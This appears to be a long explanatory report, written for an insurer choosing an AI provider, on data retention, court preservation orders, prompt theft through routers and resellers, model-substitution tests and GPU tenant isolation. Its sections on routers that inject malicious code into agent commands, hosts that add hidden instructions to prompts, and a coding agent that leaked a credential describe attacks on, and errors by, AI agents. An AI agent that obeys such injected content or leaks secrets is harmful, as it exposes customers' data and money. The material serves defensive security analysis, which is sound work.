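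In September 2026, a dispute over a mathematical proof showed how much can depend on that word. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal model had solved a famous problem about whether smooth fluid motion can break down. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and they had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that Buckmaster publicly raised concerns about whether these private drafts had played a role. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, he had asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on the sessions and got no answer.

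OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had seen none of the pair's work before its release, and that no one had accessed "specific user data" to solve the problem. It said it was unlikely, but could not rule out, that "de-identified data" derived from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. In a later, much firmer statement quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, including through training. The statement doesn't cover Buckmaster's earlier prompts or any of Alpöge's.

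None of this is evidence that OpenAI broke a ZDR agreement. It isn't clear that the pair had a business account, and Live Science points out that whether OpenAI could train on the drafts may depend on the type of account. OpenAI also says its proofs differ significantly from the pair's.

The insurer should still worry about the word "de-identified". A provider that strips the names from a prompt may decide that its promises about customer content don't cover the rest. Anthropic has such a clause for business customers. Where the contract permits, it may anonymise an organisation's data for research or statistics and keep it for longer. A claims file without the claimant's name could still contain the database password, so the insurer should try to have any such clause removed.

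OpenAI could consult its own records and still changed its position from "cannot rule out" to "impossible". A customer who suspects misuse has no such records and would find it very hard to establish either.

Anthropic's dispute was over the policy itself and did not depend on doubts about the software. From 9 June 2026, the company required 30-day data retention for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time, even when customers used them through other companies' clouds. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* described the rule as overriding earlier zero-retention agreements. Customers could keep zero retention by staying with older models. In September, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) relayed reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton had restricted their use of Anthropic's models. Nvidia was sending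 sensitive work to its own models instead.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* defends keeping data on the grounds that some attacks show up only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through, and a classifier that sees one request at a time can miss the pattern. By default no employee can read the stored conversations, and when an approved reviewer opens one, a tamper-proof log records it.

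Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds a reason for keeping data, and it should matter to the insurer. Criminals steal customers' credentials, and this is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for unusual behaviour. The document also says Anthropic did not want the data for training. The company was therefore asking customers to accept more risk from stored prompts in return for a better chance of catching misuse, a trade-off that customers with ZDR thought they had already settled.

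The safeguards are a compromise that Anthropic announced in September. A customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search the data for signs of misuse and send any warnings to the customer, without needing Anthropic's staff to review it. Anthropic says this provides the privacy of ZDR. But The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* notes that customers still have to store the data. The insurer would have a new archive of claims files to protect, including the password.

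About two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) had previewed a similar system as a way to keep offering ZDR. OpenAI's terms still allow it to make a model ineligible for ZDR for particular customers after notifying them in writing. Anthropic has offered some customers temporary ZDR on the Fable models while it introduces the new safeguards, but in *Covered Models* it reserves the right to withdraw it. So an insurer that builds its claims system on a new model can't count on keeping ZDR for as long as it uses the system.

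### Exceptions for safety

Even under zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag them. It also keeps classifier results for ZDR customers to enforce its usage policy. The law requires OpenAI to report child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images that its scanner flags as possible cases for a person to review. An insurer that sends photographs of injured children should expect the scanner to occasionally flag one by mistake.

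The insurer cannot control how often a classifier is wrong. If the insurer sends 1,000 claims files a day and the classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000, that would be about 36 files a year. If Anthropic kept each for the full two years, it would be holding about 73 at any time. These would probably be the files about assaults, overdoses and suicides, which claimants would least like a stranger to read.

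A cloud company's exceptions can depend on whose model it is running. Google's *Security controls* lists prompt logging as off by default for the open and partner models Google hosts. But Google's terms for "Advanced AI" provide for logging every prompt and response for up to 30 days. These terms cover all versions of Claude Fable and Mythos, as well as OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models. A customer can avoid this logging only if the model's maker offers ZDR and approves the project.

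It is also unclear who can read those logs. Anthropic says that the data stays in Google's cloud, while Google says that customers who want Fable 5 must enable sharing the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's tools read the logs where Google stores them. Two companies would still have access to the insurer's prompts, and the insurer may have chosen Google so that only one would.

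### When a court orders a provider to keep data

The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence. In January 2025 they complained to the court that OpenAI was deleting some of those outputs. The magistrate judge refused at that point to order OpenAI to keep them all, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete.

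OpenAI did not commit to preserving its output logs. On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Judge Wang ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. Days later, the court refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

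According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order affected ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, and API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). The court clarified on 27 May that the order excluded ChatGPT Enterprise. An ordinary API customer that sent a prompt in mid-April would have expected OpenAI to delete it in mid-May, but the prompt was now in an archive with no end date.

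OpenAI says the order didn't affect ZDR customers because there was no data to preserve, though the order contains no exemption for them. This is the best evidence that ZDR is worth having, because the court could override a promise to delete data later but couldn't preserve data that OpenAI had never stored. The case didn't test whether a court could make a provider start recording prompts that it normally discards. Demands from foreign governments also raise questions of jurisdiction.

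The two sides eventually agreed to end the arrangement. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended the general duty to preserve data as of 26 September, 136 days after it began. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving data from accounts associated with nearly 90 listed web domains, most of them apparently news sites. A customer could therefore lose the benefit of deletion because OpenAI's opponents in court had listed its domain.

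The publishers also sought chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business. Wang ordered the company on 7 November to hand over 20 million de-identified logs and refused in December to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). The district court upheld the order on 5 January 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

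OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats, or about one per 830,000 chats, according to a company filing described in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The publishers may find other uses for the rest, but most of the people in the sample probably have no connection to the dispute. De-identification would also be weak protection for a claims file, because the details of an accident can identify someone.

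The publishers still object to OpenAI's deletion of conversation logs, and they asked the court to sanction the company for this, among other things, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in November 2026 they were awaiting a ruling on summary judgment, which could decide some or all of the case without a trial.

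### What an intruder can still copy

A zero data retention (ZDR) agreement limits what a provider stores after it has answered a request. If an insurer sends the provider a claims file, an intruder can still copy the file while the host is processing it, and the insurer can't prevent this by contract.

ZDR does change the amount of data at risk. Suppose the insurer sends 1,000 files a day, and an intruder can read both the live traffic and any logs for *d* days. With 30-day logs, the intruder gets 1,000 × (30 + *d*) files, because the logs already hold 30 days of files when the intruder arrives. With ZDR and no caching, the intruder gets 1,000 × *d* files. An intruder who stays for two days gets 32,000 files with the logs and 2,000 with ZDR, so ZDR prevents about 94% of the loss. Over 60 days, the totals are 90,000 and 60,000, so ZDR prevents only a third of the loss.

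## Resellers, routers and which model answers

A ZDR agreement binds the company that signs it, but the insurer's claims file may pass through several other companies before it reaches a GPU. Many customers reach their hosts through a router, which lets them compare prices and switch hosts when one fails. OpenRouter, one of the largest, processes roughly 25 trillion tokens a day, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026). A reseller sells access to a model that another company runs. Some resellers sell through marketplaces, which send each request to whoever charges least.

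### Who reads the file on the way

Suppose the insurer sends the file to a router, the router picks a reseller, and the reseller forwards it to a host. The router and the reseller each decrypt the request and re-encrypt it for the next company, as a gateway does. Three companies have now held the diagnosis and the password in plaintext, and any of them could have copied or changed the file. The summary passes back through the same three companies.

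The insurer has a contract only with the router. The router has terms with the reseller, and the reseller presumably has terms with the host. If the host keeps the file, the insurer can complain to the router, which may have promised only to choose among hosts that declare a zero-data-retention (ZDR) policy.

The customer's privacy settings also control only the router's choice of host. Anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that an OpenRouter customer can mark a request as zero data retention (ZDR), and the router will then use only endpoints it lists as ZDR. A separate setting excludes providers that may store data, but the default allows them. Customers who only switch off training in their account settings still get providers that store prompts. None of these settings can stop the chosen host from forwarding the request to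 someone else.

The company at the end of the path may not know that it is a host. Techzine's *First large scale llmjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a criminal operation that scanned the internet for unprotected AI servers, tested them, and resold access to more than 30 model providers at reduced prices. Security Arsenal describes an experiment in which a researcher put a decoy inference server online. Strangers found it, relabelled it with the names of sought-after models, and added it to directories of free services. A real coding agent (a program that lets a model work on a developer's machine) then sent it a session containing the conversation, a list of files and the tools the agent could run.

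### Two million planted secrets

Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reported a test of what happens to prompts on such paths. HD Moore is chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos and created Metasploit, a well-known tool for testing computer defences. From July to November 2026, his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake credentials, known as canary tokens. According to Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, the planted items included Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys, server passwords and references to private code repositories. The AWS keys worked, but they opened empty accounts that logged every action.

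Dragos put each secret in only one prompt and sent that prompt to one provider, so anyone who used the secret must have read the prompt or a copy of it. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, Dragos could trace each use to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

When a prompt has gone through a router, a single use of it by a thief doesn't prove whether the router or the host leaked it. A pattern across many thefts can narrow down the source. If the stolen prompts reached one host through several routers, and thieves didn't use the prompts that those routers sent to other hosts, that one host is the likely source.

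The team also mapped the paths that requests took by including in each request the address of an image on a Dragos server. Any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time of the fetch. The team sent slightly broken requests as well. Each router wraps the error message from the next system in its own, so the message that came back revealed the chain of systems. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

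### Three breaches

Attackers had been stealing data from inside three hosting providers. The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the three companies knew until Dragos told them.

In the largest breach, the attackers stole every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the attackers tried some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials, and attempted to add their own users so they could return. They made tens of thousands of calls to AWS in total. If the insurer had sent its claims file during those periods, the attackers might have been in its claims database that afternoon.

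Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concludes that the attackers were copying traffic as it arrived, which would be at the gateway. KBY Technologies points out that this is an interpretation and that no one has confirmed the cause. If Dragos is right, the provider's retention settings did not affect the theft, because the attackers had the text before the provider could decide whether to store it.

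In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a zero-data-retention (ZDR) flag. Moore commented, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." One attacker appears to have broken into two of the three providers, since someone used secrets from both on the same rented server at almost the same time.

Dragos did not name the three companies. Together AI, which runs open models for customers, has disclosed a leak of its own. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, explains that the company had saved samples of customers' prompts from June and July in a private online repository for software testing. An AI coding agent then published the repository's access credential by mistake. An intruder downloaded the samples, which included five decoy credentials that researchers had planted. Together said it had authorised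 the collection, though few customers would have guessed that a software test could leave their prompts in a repository.

### Resellers who kept copies

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. Dragos found sellers on an inference marketplace who offered models at the lowest prices, logged the requests and read them. The sellers seemed to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them.

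One of the keys that this person tried had been sent through a different router, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace. The router's customers had no way to know this, and its operator told Dragos that it has since stopped. A stranger at home could have read the claims file of an insurer that had chosen that router carefully, because a supplier further down the chain had found a cheaper seller.

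### The laboratory that opened the links

A Chinese AI laboratory fetched the secret links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models between July and October, including about two-thirds of those marked as ZDR or "no data collection", so the privacy flags didn't reduce the fetching. Dragos's report didn't name the laboratory, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Dragos identified MiniMax as the company that exposed the data of users who had opted out of storage.

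The same fetching occurred when Dragos sent prompts to American hosts that resell the laboratory's models. This matters to any customer who chooses a third-party host to keep prompts from the model's maker. An insurer that sends a claims file to an open DeepSeek model on Nebius keeps the file from DeepSeek only if Nebius runs the weights itself. If a host forwards requests to the maker, the maker still receives the file, even though the customer paid more to prevent that.

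Dealing directly with a large American company did not always prevent link fetching either. One such provider kept visiting a secret link for more than two months after Dragos sent a single request to its search service.

Dragos also found evidence that people had handled the links. Someone posted the secret link in one of its prompts to a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after the team sent the prompt. Within two minutes, people in Beijing and Shanghai had opened the link on three desktop computers and three phones. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it had found the rest in stored data.

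### How OpenRouter and MiniMax responded

In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter announced on 22 November that it had dropped three providers, removed 125 endpoints from its ZDR list, and notified all potentially affected customers. The 125 endpoints included those of providers the researchers had flagged and others that OpenRouter removed as a precaution. The company said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

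OpenRouter is now adapting the planted-secret method for regular use and checking network paths for undisclosed forwarding. It also wants "appropriate assurances and validation" before it restores an endpoint's ZDR status. These steps are sensible, but they suggest that OpenRouter had relied rather heavily on providers' word.

OpenRouter did not name the three providers, and they may not be the three that Dragos found compromised. Based on a post on X, Miller says OpenRouter's three are "apparently" AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. Phala, which runs models on special hardware meant to keep the operator out, has itself reported a breach.

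MiniMax published its account on 24 November. According to anoni.net's summary, a security monitoring system had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, logged them and automatically visited some, including addresses from ZDR requests. MiniMax said it had switched this off on the forwarding paths it had confirmed and deleted the stored addresses. It also said that, apart from the visits, it had found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

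Security systems do visit links to look for malicious sites, and this account could also explain the Feishu chat. An employee investigating Dragos's complaint could have searched the logs for the eight characters, found the whole address and posted it to colleagues. The chat therefore proves that someone had stored the link, but it doesn't necessarily prove Dragos's conclusion that they had stored the full prompt.

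Scanning links for danger doesn't explain everything, though. A program on another cloud later tried to copy private code repositories that Dragos had mentioned in prompts, but only when the prompts went to this laboratory's models. A link scanner would not normally try to copy repositories.

Even by MiniMax's own account, its system stored part of the content of zero-data-retention (ZDR) requests. 송 (2026) reported in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* that someone or something had opened the test links 40 to 130 hours after the prompts were sent. The links must have been stored somewhere for days. Private web addresses often work like passwords, since anyone who has one can open the page. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed.

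### What planted secrets cannot show

The study detects a reader only if the reader uses the secret. Someone who collects prompts to train a model, or to learn about claimants' illnesses, has no reason to try an AWS key. A careful thief might also suspect a trap and not use the key.

The gap can be large. If *r* is the fraction of prompts that someone reads and *u* is the chance that a reader uses the secret, the study can measure only *r* × *u*. Suppose the team sends 1,000 secrets to one host and nobody uses any of them. By a standard statistical rule, *r* × *u* is then below about 0.3% (3/1,000) with 95% confidence. If readers use one secret in a hundred, they could still have read up to 30% of the prompts. If they never use secrets, the result sets no limit on *r*. A clean record is therefore only weak evidence that a host is safe.

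The findings don't give a rate for the industry, because Dragos did not choose the services at random. Logging in with a stolen key and trying to create a new user has no innocent explanation, so it deserves more weight than opening a link, which a machine may do for harmless reasons.

Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests along with the bait. That is likely, but a thief could have kept only text that looks like a credential. Such a thief would still have kept this insurer's file, because it contains a database password, but might have discarded an ordinary claims file.

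### Whether the host runs the model it advertises

A host that receives the file can also mishandle the answer. While tracing its routes, Dragos found a seller that adds about 1,000 hidden tokens, or around 4,000 characters, to every prompt. That is plenty of room for instructions that change what the model writes.

A host's most obvious temptation is to run something cheaper than the customer ordered. It could use a smaller model, or compress the right one by quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. If the insurer's model has 70 billion weights at 16 bits each, they take up 140 gigabytes, too much for one 80-gigabyte H100. At 4 bits they take up 35 gigabytes and fit. Compression is legitimate when the host discloses it, and it often reduces quality only slightly. But routers and marketplaces send traffic to the lowest bidder, so a host that compresses secretly can undercut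 an honest one.

A customer can't identify the model by asking its name, since the host can add an instruction that dictates the reply. Running a benchmark (a set of questions with known answers) is better but expensive. If the true model scores exactly 80% and the compressed one 79%, the customer would need about 12,500 questions to detect the difference 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate.

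In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared the main ways of detecting model substitution and tested them against hosts that tried to hide it. They found that tests based only on the text of the answers had serious limits, especially when the host compressed the model or swapped in another one only some of the time.

To see why, it helps to know how a good text-based test works. Models choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt produces a range of answers. Two hosts running the same model in the same way should produce the same range. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers from a host and from a trusted copy of the model and measured how similar they were, for instance by counting the positions at which two answers matched. They then calculated:

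gap = (average similarity within the trusted answers) + (average similarity within the host's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

If the averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, the gap is 0.60 + 0.62 − 1.10 = 0.12. For identical models, it should be close to zero. To check whether 0.12 could be due to chance, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random many times, and counts how often the gap is at least that large.

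With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of altered models. When Gao and colleagues applied it to commercial services in 2024, 11 of 31 endpoints gave answers that did not match those from the weights Meta had released. A software bug or an undisclosed setting could also shift the answers, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that the host was cheating.

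A dishonest host can weaken this test by substituting the cheap model for only some requests. If it does so for a fraction *a* of them, the gap shrinks to *a*² times its full size. At 10%, the gap is a hundredth as large and the tester needs roughly a hundred times as many answers, but the host saves only a tenth as much money. A cleverer host would recognise the test prompts and send only those to the real model.

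Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that is harder for the host to recognise because the auditor sends ordinary prompts, as a customer would. For each prompt, the auditor also generates many answers on a trusted copy of the model, scores them all, and notes where the host's answer ranks. Over many prompts, the host's ranks will be spread evenly from top to bottom if the models are the same, and will bunch together if the host's model differs from the trusted copy. The method beat earlier tests when the number of queries was limited.

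Cai and colleagues found stronger evidence in log probabilities, the numbers a model assigns to possible next tokens. Even slight compression shifts these numbers, but many hosts don't return them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't need them. The host and the auditor use the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, so they should produce the same text apart from small differences caused by hardware. This method distinguished a 4-bit model from the original almost perfectly within 300 output tokens, but it requires the host to cooperate on how it uses the seed.

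All of these comparisons need a trusted copy of the model. If the model is open, the auditor can run its own copy. An insurer that could run one would hardly need the host, so the natural auditor is a router or an independent laboratory that tests on behalf of many customers. Only the maker has the original of a closed model. Anyone can compare a cloud company's version with the maker's own API, but nobody outside the maker can tell whether it has replaced the model in both places.

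### Answers that an agent will execute

Statistical tests are of little use against a host or router that alters one answer in a million. One altered answer may do limited harm when a person reads it, but it can do more when an agent acts on it. The agent's software sends the model a list of available tools, the model replies with a command, and the software runs it.

Suppose the insurer gives an agent access to its payment system. The model answers with an instruction to pay a claimant, and a router on the path changes the account number. The router doesn't need to break the encryption on either connection, because it is a legitimate endpoint of both. The agent can't tell that the instruction was changed.

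Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers bought on shopping sites and 400 free ones from public forums. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into answers, and two routers did so only under certain conditions, which makes them harder to catch in a test. These were obscure services, so the result is weak evidence about large commercial routers. But developers do use such services, often carelessly. Xcitium's *Malicious LLM Routers* describes decoy relay services used by many agents in "YOLO mode", meaning they ran commands without asking for permission.

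### Proving a single answer

A cryptographic proof of inference can protect even a single answer. The host publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short value that binds the host to them without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that these weights, applied to this prompt, produce this output. The customer's software checks the proof, and the check fails if the host used other weights or a router changed an account number in the answer.

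Checking a computation can take far fewer steps than repeating it. Most of a model's work is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. If a host claims that A × B = C for *n* × *n* matrices, redoing the multiplication takes about *n*³ steps. The checker can instead pick a random list of numbers *r* and compare A × (B × *r*) with C × *r*, which takes about 3*n*² steps. For *n* = 8,192, that is 200 million steps instead of 550 billion. A wrong C will almost certainly fail this test, because the host could not know *r* in advance. Proof systems for language models extend this idea so that the checker doesn't need to see the weights.

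However, producing the proof takes a lot of computing. Sun, Li and Zhang's *zkLLM* (2024) reports proving one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in just under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that speed, proving the insurer's 1,000 summaries a day would take up to 250 hours of computing, or about 11 machines running around the clock, for a model much smaller than the insurer's. Such systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, so the proof covers a close approximation of the model.

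To detect substitution, the insurer only needs proofs for a random sample of answers, chosen after the host has committed to all of them. If the host had used a cheaper model for 10% of the answers, 50 random checks would have a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of exposing it. At zkLLM's speed, those 50 proofs would take about 12 hours of computing.

Spot checks don't work against tampering, because an insurer that checks 1% of answers has a 99% chance of missing a single altered payment instruction. An agent that moves money would need a proof for each instruction before acting on it. Waiting 15 minutes for a proof might be acceptable for a payment, but not for a coding agent that runs a command every few seconds.

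The insurer also needs to know that the commitment belongs to the right model. Anyone can compute an open model's commitment from the published weights, but customers of a closed model have to trust its maker, which could secretly commit to a compressed version and still pass every check. This kind of proof also doesn't keep the claims file private from the host, which needs the plaintext to produce the proof and can keep a copy.

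## Isolation between customers on shared hardware

A host can run the right model and keep no copies of a customer's claims file, yet still expose the file to another customer. GPUs are expensive, and sharing them among several customers leaves fewer idle. SiliconANGLE's *Multi-tenancy expands secure enterprise AI infrastructure* (2026) describes infrastructure providers doing this to sell spare capacity by the token.

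Isolation means that no tenant can read, change or interrupt another tenant's work. Taken strictly, this also rules out guessing another tenant's prompts from the timing of replies, which may be possible even on a correctly configured host. Many of the failures researchers have found are simpler and happened because an operator misconfigured a boundary or did not update it.

### Six boundaries

Customers can share a server, the network between servers, or the software that manages the servers, so a host needs more than one boundary between customers.

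| Boundary | How it separates tenants | What one mistake exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Each tenant's programs run in their own package, on an operating system that everyone on the server shares | Every tenant on that server |
| Virtual machine | Each tenant has its own operating system, and a hypervisor divides the hardware | Every tenant on that server, if the mistake is in the hypervisor |
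| Bare metal | Each tenant has the whole server while renting it | Data left behind by the last tenant, or the next tenant's data |
| Network partition | Switches carry traffic only between machines of the same tenant | The names of other tenants' machines, and perhaps a route to them |
| Management network | Only the operator can reach the controllers that start, wipe and repair servers | A path to restarting or wiping other tenants' servers |
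| Control software | Each tenant has its own copy of the programs that assign work to machines | Potentially every tenant in the cluster |

On a single server, a container is the weakest boundary, a virtual machine is stronger, and bare metal is the strongest because no other tenant uses the server. A tenant needs the last three boundaries in the table whichever of these it rents. Flaws in those three also tend to spread further. An escape from a container reaches one server, while a flaw in shared control software can reach the whole cluster of servers it manages.

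Customers of an LLM provider's API usually don't even get their own containers, because one serving engine batches their requests together. In that case, the boundaries in the table separate the provider from other tenants of any cloud it rents.

Isolation boundaries protect best when combined. Suppose a host has a known flaw in its container software on 10% of days and one in its hypervisor on 1% of days. If containers are the only boundary, a skilled attacker can escape on 10% of days. If the operator puts each tenant's containers inside a separate virtual machine, the attacker needs both flaws at once, which happens on 0.1% of days (10% × 1%) if the flaws are independent. They often aren't, because an operator that neglects one update will probably neglect others.

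Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis call a design bad if a single mistake immediately exposes one tenant's data to another. Their list of bad designs starts with containers on shared hardware and also includes relying on virtual machines alone, which they consider less serious but still risky.

### A container flaw that outlived its fix

*NVIDIAScape*, by the cloud security company Wiz, gives an example of how containers fail. It describes a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the program that gives containers access to a server's GPUs. To set up that access, the toolkit runs a helper program with full control of the server. The helper accepted some settings from the tenant's container, and a malicious tenant could use them to make the helper run the tenant's own code. The tenant could then take over the server, along with the data and models of everyone on it.

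Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA in May 2025, and NVIDIA published a fix in July. The flaw's severity score was 9.0 out of 10. Keeping a server off the public internet does not prevent the attack, because it arrives inside a container that a customer uploads. The flaw's entry in the public register, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), includes a July assessment by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. CISA noted no exploitation but rated the technical impact as "total".

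A year later, Nanos and colleagues tried the same flaw on rented GPU machines and found that it still worked at multiple providers. They escaped from the container and gained full control of the virtual machine underneath. They did not try to break out of the virtual machine, so operators that had used both boundaries still had one left. The article also lists escapes from virtual machines among its findings, but gives much less evidence for them.

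Flaws can last this long because patching is slow. Only a handful of the neoclouds had an automated system to monitor new security notices, and the others largely patched on a fixed cycle of a month or longer. With a monthly cycle, a flaw that becomes public on a random day stays unpatched for about 15 days on average, even if no patch is missed.

### The SemiAnalysis tests

SemiAnalysis, which rates GPU clouds, tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. Working from a customer's position, its staff looked for publicly known software flaws and incorrect settings, and they invented no new attacks. They used AI models to help write the test programs. An attacker with an ordinary customer account could have done much the same.

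The most common exposure Nanos and colleagues describe is metadata, which is information about a tenant's work other than the work itself. They saw other tenants' metadata through open management controllers, poorly separated networks, shared storage and monitoring dashboards. If the insurer were one of those tenants, a stranger might learn its name, its project names and how many requests it sends, but not the claimant's diagnosis. The exposed machine names and addresses would still help someone plan an attack on the insurer.

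One provider gave each tenant a dashboard with charts of that tenant's machines. The researchers investigated after their dashboard also showed someone else's machine. They found that the dashboard fetched its data from a shared database, using a single key that could read every tenant's logs and measurements. The dashboard filtered out other tenants' data only when displaying the charts. The tenants included banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and the national intelligence agency of the country where the test took place.

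The key gave access to GPU use, project names, the folders where tenants stored files, and the number of requests to their vLLM servers. Logs are a greater danger than measurements. If a tenant had turned on request logging in vLLM and sent those logs to the shared database, the key might have exposed prompts as well.

Two other providers had made mistakes on InfiniBand, a fast network that links GPU servers so they can work on one model together. InfiniBand separates tenants with partition keys. Two machines can communicate only if they hold a key to the same partition, and a machine can hold several keys. One provider had created a new partition for the researchers' cluster but left the default partition active. A standard query then listed 532 hostnames and endpoints, including those of other customers. The researchers stopped there and did not test whether they could read anything on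 those machines.

That test appears to date from November 2025, before the main round. The provider's marketing team later asked SemiAnalysis twice to remove or rephrase the sentence about the visible endpoints, because it could damage the brand. The team said the engineers had already fixed the keys by then.

At the other provider, the researchers' four machines could not reach one another over InfiniBand, but they could find 80 machines on the network. The provider said it had rushed to hand over the cluster before finishing its setup. The mistake had broken the service as well as the isolation, so a paying customer would probably have complained quickly. A customer would not notice the default partition or the monitoring key, because the service worked despite those flaws.

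### A chain of ordinary errors

The most serious case began with Kubernetes, a widely used program that decides which server runs each container. The provider used vCluster, software that gives each tenant what looks like its own Kubernetes system. Underneath, the tenants shared servers and some of the control software. The provider had made three further mistakes:

- The software on the cluster was more than two years out of date.
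- The rules that should have blocked traffic between tenants by default did not work properly.
- The program that starts containers on each server was reachable from the public internet.

Nanos and colleagues found three possible ways to steal another tenant's credentials or run code in its account. They built one in an afternoon and used it to run code from their own account in a second account that the provider had set up for them. The test proves that the boundary could fail, but not that anyone had attacked a real customer.

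The prominent token seller that served customers through a router also ran on that cluster. An attacker who used the same flaw against the seller could have read its customers' prompts and changed the answers they received. If the insurer had been one of those customers, the security of its claims file and its agent's payment instructions would have depended on the neocloud's settings.

The maker of vCluster replied in *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) that the provider had ignored vCluster's documentation. With "shared nodes", each tenant gets separate control software, but its containers may run on the same servers as other tenants' containers. This suits departments of one company, but a cloud that sells to strangers should use "private nodes", where each tenant also has its own servers or virtual machines on its own part of the network.

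This is a fair defence of the product, but a setting that is safe for departments and dangerous for strangers is easy to get wrong. The vendor concedes the general point in a heading that reads "No boundary survives misconfiguration". It also lists questions for operators, including one that buyers could ask too, which is whether two tenants ever take turns on the same physical GPU.

### The computer on the network card

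Many GPU servers contain a second computer. NVIDIA's BlueField looks like a network card, but it has its own processor, memory and operating system. Neoclouds use it to run firewalls and keep tenants' traffic apart, which frees the server's main processor for other work. Nanos and colleagues say NVIDIA's reference design practically requires these cards for a server's connections to the outside world and to storage.

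The card can enforce rules on a tenant only if the tenant can't control the card. According to Nanos and colleagues, NVIDIA ships it in a mode that trusts the server's administrator. That administrator is an employee in a company's own data centre, but on rented bare metal it is the tenant, whom the neocloud wants the card to restrain.

Suppose a criminal rents a server for a week, and the insurer rents it next. If the neocloud has left the link between server and card open, the criminal can replace the card's software. The neocloud then erases the server's disks and reinstalls its operating system, but the criminal's software remains because the card stores it separately. The insurer gets a server that looks new, with a card that can copy, redirect or block whatever passes through it. TLS would still protect claims files on their way to the server, but the card could read anything the server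 sent to storage unencrypted.

In early checks of a handful of providers, the researchers found at least one server with this link open. They didn't report finding any tampered cards. Two precautions would stop the attack. NVIDIA offers a stricter mode in which the server can't manage the card, and a neocloud can also reload the card's software and firmware between tenants. A customer can check whether the link is open, but would find it much harder to tell what a previous tenant had done through it.

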